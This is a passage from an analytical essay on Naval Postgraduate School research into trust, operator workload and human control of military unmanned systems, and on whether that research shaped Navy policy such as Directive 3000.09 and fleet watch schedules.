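Yurkovich and colleagues attributed the lack of significant results to the small sample, which a snowstorm had cut from a planned 50 Marines to 40. But losing ten people mattered less than they suggest. Fifty Marines would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.72 standard deviations, the size Yurkovich had taken from earlier research, and 40 still gave about 72%. An effect of that size would have raised trust by almost 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher. A small benefit is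 still possible, but the survey is evidence against one as large as Yurkovich planned for.

There are better reasons not to conclude that training is useless. The Marines had little to lose if the robot failed, and trust matters most when people are vulnerable. The researchers also treated fewer looks at the robot's video as a sign of more trust. That is doubtful because, as Yurkovich acknowledged, a Marine who thinks he has taught a robot may watch it out of curiosity. When Yurkovich analyzed how long each look lasted, he dropped four people who had watched only one of the two screens. If looking less means trusting more, these four trusted the robot either the most or the least, so they were the most informative cases.

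The larger gap is that the robot's script contained no planned mistakes. Commanders need Marines to trust a robot when it is reliable and doubt it when it isn't. An experiment in which the robot sometimes failed could have shown whether training helps people judge when to trust it.

Press coverage was more positive than the results. Chagoya (2020), in *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming*, quotes Fitzpatrick's conclusion that Marines who are involved from the start "would trust the unmanned capability to a greater extent." The experiment did not show that, and the paper he co-wrote reported "no indications or trends on trust." McGuire was more careful and told Chagoya that a trend, if it continued, might suggest a link between training time and trust. Fitzpatrick also recalled that some Marines had asked how the game's data got into the robot. He took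 this to mean they were watching the researchers closely, but it may also mean that some of them doubted the story the experiment depended on.

C4ISRNET, a defense news site, said Yurkovich's main takeaway was that Marines won't trust AI unless they understand it and train with it regularly. That was the premise of his thesis, not a finding. The article mentions only near the end that the research reached no definitive conclusion about which method worked better. It then cites a survey in which most of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. The survey may show that distrust is common, but it doesn't show that training would reduce it.

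Later NPS students continued to study trust, but more often in software that advises people than in robots. Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a thesis supervised by McGuire, analyzed ways to influence how far military units trust AI. Scott Humr, a Marine lieutenant colonel, chose to study how trust in AI-supported decisions changes over time, which a single survey at the end of an experiment cannot show. In the NPS Foundation's *Lt. Col. Scott Humr, USMC*, an interview from before he finished his doctorate in Information Sciences, he says he worried about both too much trust and too little. To illustrate the danger of too much trust, he explains that slight changes to an image can fool a classifier when they would not fool a small child. The interview does not include experimental results.

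In his December 2023 NPS thesis, Linus Torner studied whether asking people to rate their trust partway through a task affects their reliance on automation. If it does, researchers who ask repeatedly to track change over time could alter the behavior they are trying to measure.

### Several aircraft in trouble at once

Trust is of limited use to an operator with no attention to spare. In 2021 McGuire and Aurelio Monarrez studied six operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, for Naval Special Warfare Command. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* describes how the operators worked with four simulated aircraft in scenarios that all involved emergencies. In one scenario, the engines of all four aircraft failed. In another, two aircraft had engine failures while the other two climbed out of control, so the operator had to choose between saving an aircraft and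 keeping another out of forbidden airspace.

Besides the airspace violations by five of the six, the problems included a collision, misdiagnosed faults and unnoticed faults. Operators said they struggled with two or more simultaneous errors and got tunnel vision. Their pupils widened when they had more than one aircraft, which McGuire and Monarrez took as a sign of greater mental load. But pupils also widen with stress and changes in light, and the one-page poster gives no measurements. Each added aircraft also brought its own emergency, so the effect of more aircraft is hard to separate from that of more emergencies.

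McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators "are not yet prepared" to control several aircraft each. Six people are too few to estimate how often operators would fail. Even if they were a random sample, five failures out of six would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. Still, a small sample can reveal a serious problem, and the operators' own accounts match their mistakes. The conclusion holds for several emergencies at once, but the study is much weaker evidence about routine flights, in which one aircraft might need help while the others fly normally. Sebalj's participants, who had four simulated drones and a map, faced a situation closer to routine flight.

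A study from outside NPS seems to point the other way. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA program on robot swarms, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person at a time, wearing a virtual reality headset, supervised small ground robots and drones searching a mock town.

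The supervisor did not fly the drones herself. She could order a survey of the outside of a building, and software would choose nearby drones with the right cameras. The drones planned their own routes, and a fresh one could take over when another's battery ran low. If a mock enemy disabled a drone, the drone flew back and landed without her help. The ScanEagle operators, by contrast, had to work through emergency procedures for each aircraft, so every failure added to their work.

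The number of vehicles is therefore a poor measure of what one person can handle. If each of 100 robots needs 30 seconds of attention an hour, at different times, the total is 50 minutes, which is exhausting but possible. Four aircraft that each need three minutes of attention immediately are too many, although they need only 12 minutes in total.

The OFFSET result is also limited because Adams and colleagues tested only two supervisors, both from the team that had developed the swarm, who knew the system far better than an ordinary soldier would. An algorithm estimated their workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, along with a model of visual demands. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 390, although the abstract says workload crossed the threshold "frequently." The low percentage is reassuring only if the overload did not occur when decisions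 mattered most. Losing a cheap robot in an exercise is also less serious than having a drone stray into airspace that other aircraft are using.

An algorithm that detects when an operator is overloaded could also have the machine take over more of the work, an approach engineers call adaptive automation. But the operator could then lose track of which tasks are still hers. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, an NPS dissertation for an Army aviation and missile center, addressed the side effects of such systems.

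## Did the research shape Navy policy on human control?

Dozens of governments have shown interest in a treaty that would require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and regulate the rest. Governments disagree about what the phrase means, but supporters broadly mean that people must keep real, informed influence over what a weapon does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

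The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the military to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The U.S. government says that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander might exercise it by deciding where and for how long to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. Many supporters of meaningful human control would ask whether anyone could still stop the weapon once it was deployed.

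The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review them before development and again before deployment, unless they are exempt. In War on the Rocks, a former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive recalled that people had misread the original 2012 version. Advocacy groups seemed to think the military was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons.

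The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Defense Department 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum was partly intended to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." A week after it was issued, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians.

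In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that members of Congress have also proposed writing human judgment and some of the directive's testing rules into law, but that their bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

Research on operators matters under either standard, because a person can officially be in charge but have little control. The crew of the Stark could have challenged the Iraqi fighter but thought it was friendly. Many Predator crew members thought they might doze off at work, and the ScanEagle operators had more emergencies than they could handle. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to veto an attack. If she needs four seconds to notice the message and fifteen to check the video, the attack goes ahead before she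 can decide, even though she officially had the power to stop it.

The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But a good display is less useful to an operator who is watching three other aircraft or has been awake for 20 hours.

Older findings may not carry over to newer machines, either. Chiou and Lee point out in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that research on trust has helped explain when people rely on automation. But that research mostly assumed a person supervising a machine with a well-defined job, and more capable, interactive AI systems no longer fit that assumption.

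### Orders that software can check

The NPS project closest to this debate tried to build limits into the orders that an unmanned vehicle receives. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) described it in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, which they wrote for the school's Undersea Warfare Academic Group, not the HSI program. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon paid for the work under a cooperative research agreement, and Wu was one of its engineers.

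The approach grew out of experience with two robot submarines. In the 1990s, NPS researchers gave the first, Phoenix, software meant to reason like a submarine commander. It worked at sea, but they realized they could not, in general, prove that such reasoning was correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a simpler logic, with a fixed set of steps and rules for what follows each one, which let them check every possible outcome in advance.

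Neither submarine had ethical constraints in its software. In the early 2010s the researchers decided that larger and more powerful robots would need them, and added a third possible outcome to each step of a mission.

A planner now divides a mission into phases, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception. If a vehicle deploys successfully, it goes on to the next phase. If it fails, it tries to fix the problem. An exception, which can be an actual or imminent violation of an ethical constraint, sends it to a phase where it holds or waits for instructions. The researchers' mission for rescuing a sailor overboard has eight phases with three outcomes each. That makes 24 branches, few enough for a person to read and a computer to check exhaustively. Repeated phases also need a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a minimum battery level, or the vehicle could search indefinitely.

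The planner writes the orders in a structured language whose terms resemble ordinary naval ones. Software checks that the orders are complete and that the numbers are within bounds. It then translates the orders into simple statements that link each mission to its goals, constraints and end conditions, and to the equipment the vehicle needs. A second program looks for contradictions among the statements. The planner can also query the statements to check whether the orders meet the rules of engagement. A query might reveal that a vehicle could reach the attack phase without first requesting permission. Finally, the planner runs the mission in a simulator.

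Checking the orders with software is useful because a gap is much easier to fix before the vehicle leaves. Brutzman and colleagues wanted commanders to be confident that a vehicle would do what they ordered and nothing they had forbidden. Software can check whether the orders include these requirements and limits, but it is harder to establish that the vehicle will follow them at sea.

### The hospital ship

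Brutzman and colleagues designed four test missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, a robot helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, and in the second it tracks a distant lifeboat. In the third it confronts pirates and may escalate to lethal force. In the fourth, an enemy makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship.

They describe two versions of the fourth mission. In one, the orders go straight from sensing to deciding to acting. The unmanned vehicles detect a warship's signals, a swarm attacks the source, and the result is a war crime. In the other, the vehicles classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a person has to confirm the classification, which gives her a chance to notice the deception. The vehicles also need her authorization to use lethal force, so they cannot counterattack automatically.

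The second set of orders is clearly better, but it prevents the attack only if the person recognizes the hospital ship. The software can verify that someone must confirm the target, but it can't verify that she will be right. If her screen shows only the false signals, she has the same misleading evidence as the machine. A camera might show her a white hull with red crosses, but perhaps not at night or from 30 miles away. If she has already confirmed 20 genuine warships that day, she may approve the next one without looking carefully.

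The researchers' view of AI supports part of this objection. They rejected AI for the top level of mission control because its inferences are unpredictable and easily confused. But a vehicle that distinguishes warships from hospital ships needs some form of pattern recognition, even if a person or a fixed set of rules decides what happens next.

The closest thing to a reply is in slides from the same year, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, in which Brutzman and Blais (2020) distinguish trusted orders from trusted execution. Most of their measures for execution protect communications. Encryption keeps the enemy from reading messages, digital signatures confirm who gave an order, and a shared record would reveal missing messages. If an enemy hijacked a vehicle and used it to attack a neutral ship, the record could help prove that no American commander had ordered it. These measures do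 not help a vehicle or its operator identify a ship.

Brutzman and Blais also recommended trying the security measures on robots in the field and having testers attack the system. Brutzman and colleagues proposed that robots qualify for missions much as sailors do, by testing their real hardware and software in a virtual environment. These tests could address the objection about sensors if they included deceptive data, but tired and busy operators would have to take part to address the objection about people.

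Until someone does that, the evidence does not justify the report's conclusion that control over long distances is "now possible" even when an enemy is jamming or deceiving the vehicle. If jamming blocks permission to fire, the vehicle will not fire, which protects the hospital ship but may leave its own fleet undefended against a real warship. A commander could instead authorize attacks in advance, but then nobody would confirm the target.

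### Sponsors and graduates

The project's members say on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* page that they aim to comply with existing guidance and "provide inputs to emerging policy guidance." Brutzman and colleagues recommended briefing the managers of the Navy's shared software for controlling unmanned vehicles and working with the offices that set requirements. The project page mentions no guidance that used the project's ideas.

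The project cannot be the source of the American standard. The Pentagon, not the Navy, issued the directive, and the phrase about human judgment was already in the 2012 version. Brutzman and colleagues accepted the directive and asked how it applied to unmanned undersea vehicles. McCauley and Matsangas had said in 2004 that weapons launches should be reserved for people, but many others held the same view, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

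The research is more likely to have influenced policy through its sponsors. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory commissioned the research on robots in fire teams, and Naval Special Warfare Command was the client for the ScanEagle study. In 2011 the Secretary of the Navy had NPS set up CRUSER, a consortium for research and education on unmanned systems, which later supported the Ethical Control work.

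But sponsors often choose the research question, so the Navy also influences the school. A Navy decision that changed because of a study would be evidence that the school influenced the Navy. An example would be a rule, adopted because of the ScanEagle experiment, that limited each operator to one aircraft until the software improved.

Graduates could carry the ideas into acquisition offices. Tonthat reports in *Human Systems Integration Lab presents research projects to NPS President* that Ann Rondeau, the school's president, told students to become "missionaries for HSI." Their influence may matter a good deal but is nearly impossible to trace, because an officer who persuades a program manager to pay for a better display is unlikely to cite a course she took in Monterey. The program was also small compared with the acquisition workforce and did not emphasize autonomy.

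### Watch schedules

The best example of the Navy directly adopting the program's research concerns sleep. Tonthat, a Navy journalist writing for the school, says the HSI program developed watch schedules that match the body's natural rhythm and that the Navy implemented them "fleetwide."

On one traditional schedule, which sailors call "five and dime," a sailor stands watch for five hours and has ten hours off. Because the cycle lasts 15 hours, her watches start at different times each day. If her first watch starts at midnight, the next four start at 3 p.m., 6 a.m., 9 p.m. and noon, and she does not start at midnight again for five days. Her body clock cannot keep up with these changes. With three hours on and nine off, the cycle lasts 12 hours, and she stands the same two watches every day.

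The better schedule, three hours of watch in every 12, requires four groups of watchstanders, while five hours in every 15 requires three. Each sailor stands watch for six hours a day instead of eight, but the ship has to train four people for every post. If it has only three, it can use four hours on and eight off, which also keeps watches at the same times each day but leaves everyone with eight hours of watch. The program teaches this kind of trade-off between manpower, training and performance.

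In November 2017 the command in charge of the Navy's surface ships issued a fatigue policy that called for schedules like these. Two destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, had collided with merchant ships that summer, and 17 sailors had died. Nita Shattuck's group had already studied watch schedules for years and had a remedy ready, but the collisions probably did more than the research to make the Navy act.

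The word "fleetwide" also needs qualifying, because the 2017 policy covered only surface ships, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that ships were following it inconsistently. The credit to NPS comes from the school's own news office. Still, the claim is believable, and it is far more specific than anything the school says about autonomy. The schedules may also have improved human control of machines, since a rested sailor is better able to notice an automated system's mistakes. But the Navy adopted them to reduce fatigue, not to decide how much a weapon may do by itself.

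### Other advisers and NATO

No known document establishes that NPS research shaped a Navy decision about human control. A citation in one of the Navy's strategies for unmanned or autonomous systems would be better evidence of such influence.

Other organizations have more direct access to the Navy's leaders. Congress created the Naval Research Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise them on science, and the committee reported on autonomy in 2012. The Center for Naval Analyses is a federally funded research center that works for the Navy and Marine Corps. One of its analysts, Larry Lewis, argued in 2018 that human control should cover the whole process of choosing and attacking a target, not only the final decision to fire.

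Formal access does not prove that the Navy took their advice, but it makes attribution harder because Lewis's argument is close to what an HSI researcher might say. If the same point appeared in a Navy strategy without a citation, nobody could tell whether it came from the Naval Postgraduate School, Lewis or the Navy's own experience.

NATO researchers have since used HSI as the framework for a report on human control, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. Released on January 14, 2026, it presents 17 approaches, including technical design, support for situation awareness, and training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The researchers concluded that control depends on people, equipment and organizations together, rather than being a feature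 engineers can add to a machine, and that it needs attention for as long as the system is in use.

They also distinguish control in real time from control exercised beforehand. In the NPS studies, the ScanEagle operators had to control their aircraft in real time, while the Ethical Control project relies heavily on orders written beforehand. Its operators therefore have less to do during a mission, but the planner has to anticipate what the vehicle will encounter.

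At a related symposium on information warfare, the NATO Science and Technology Organization warned that human factors could again become "the first victim of speed."

HSI is an international field that many institutions teach, so the NATO report's title is not evidence that NPS shaped it. The group began work in 2020 with scientists from the United States and five European countries, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *New NATO working group on controllability of intelligent systems* (2020). It is unclear whether any of the Americans came from NPS.
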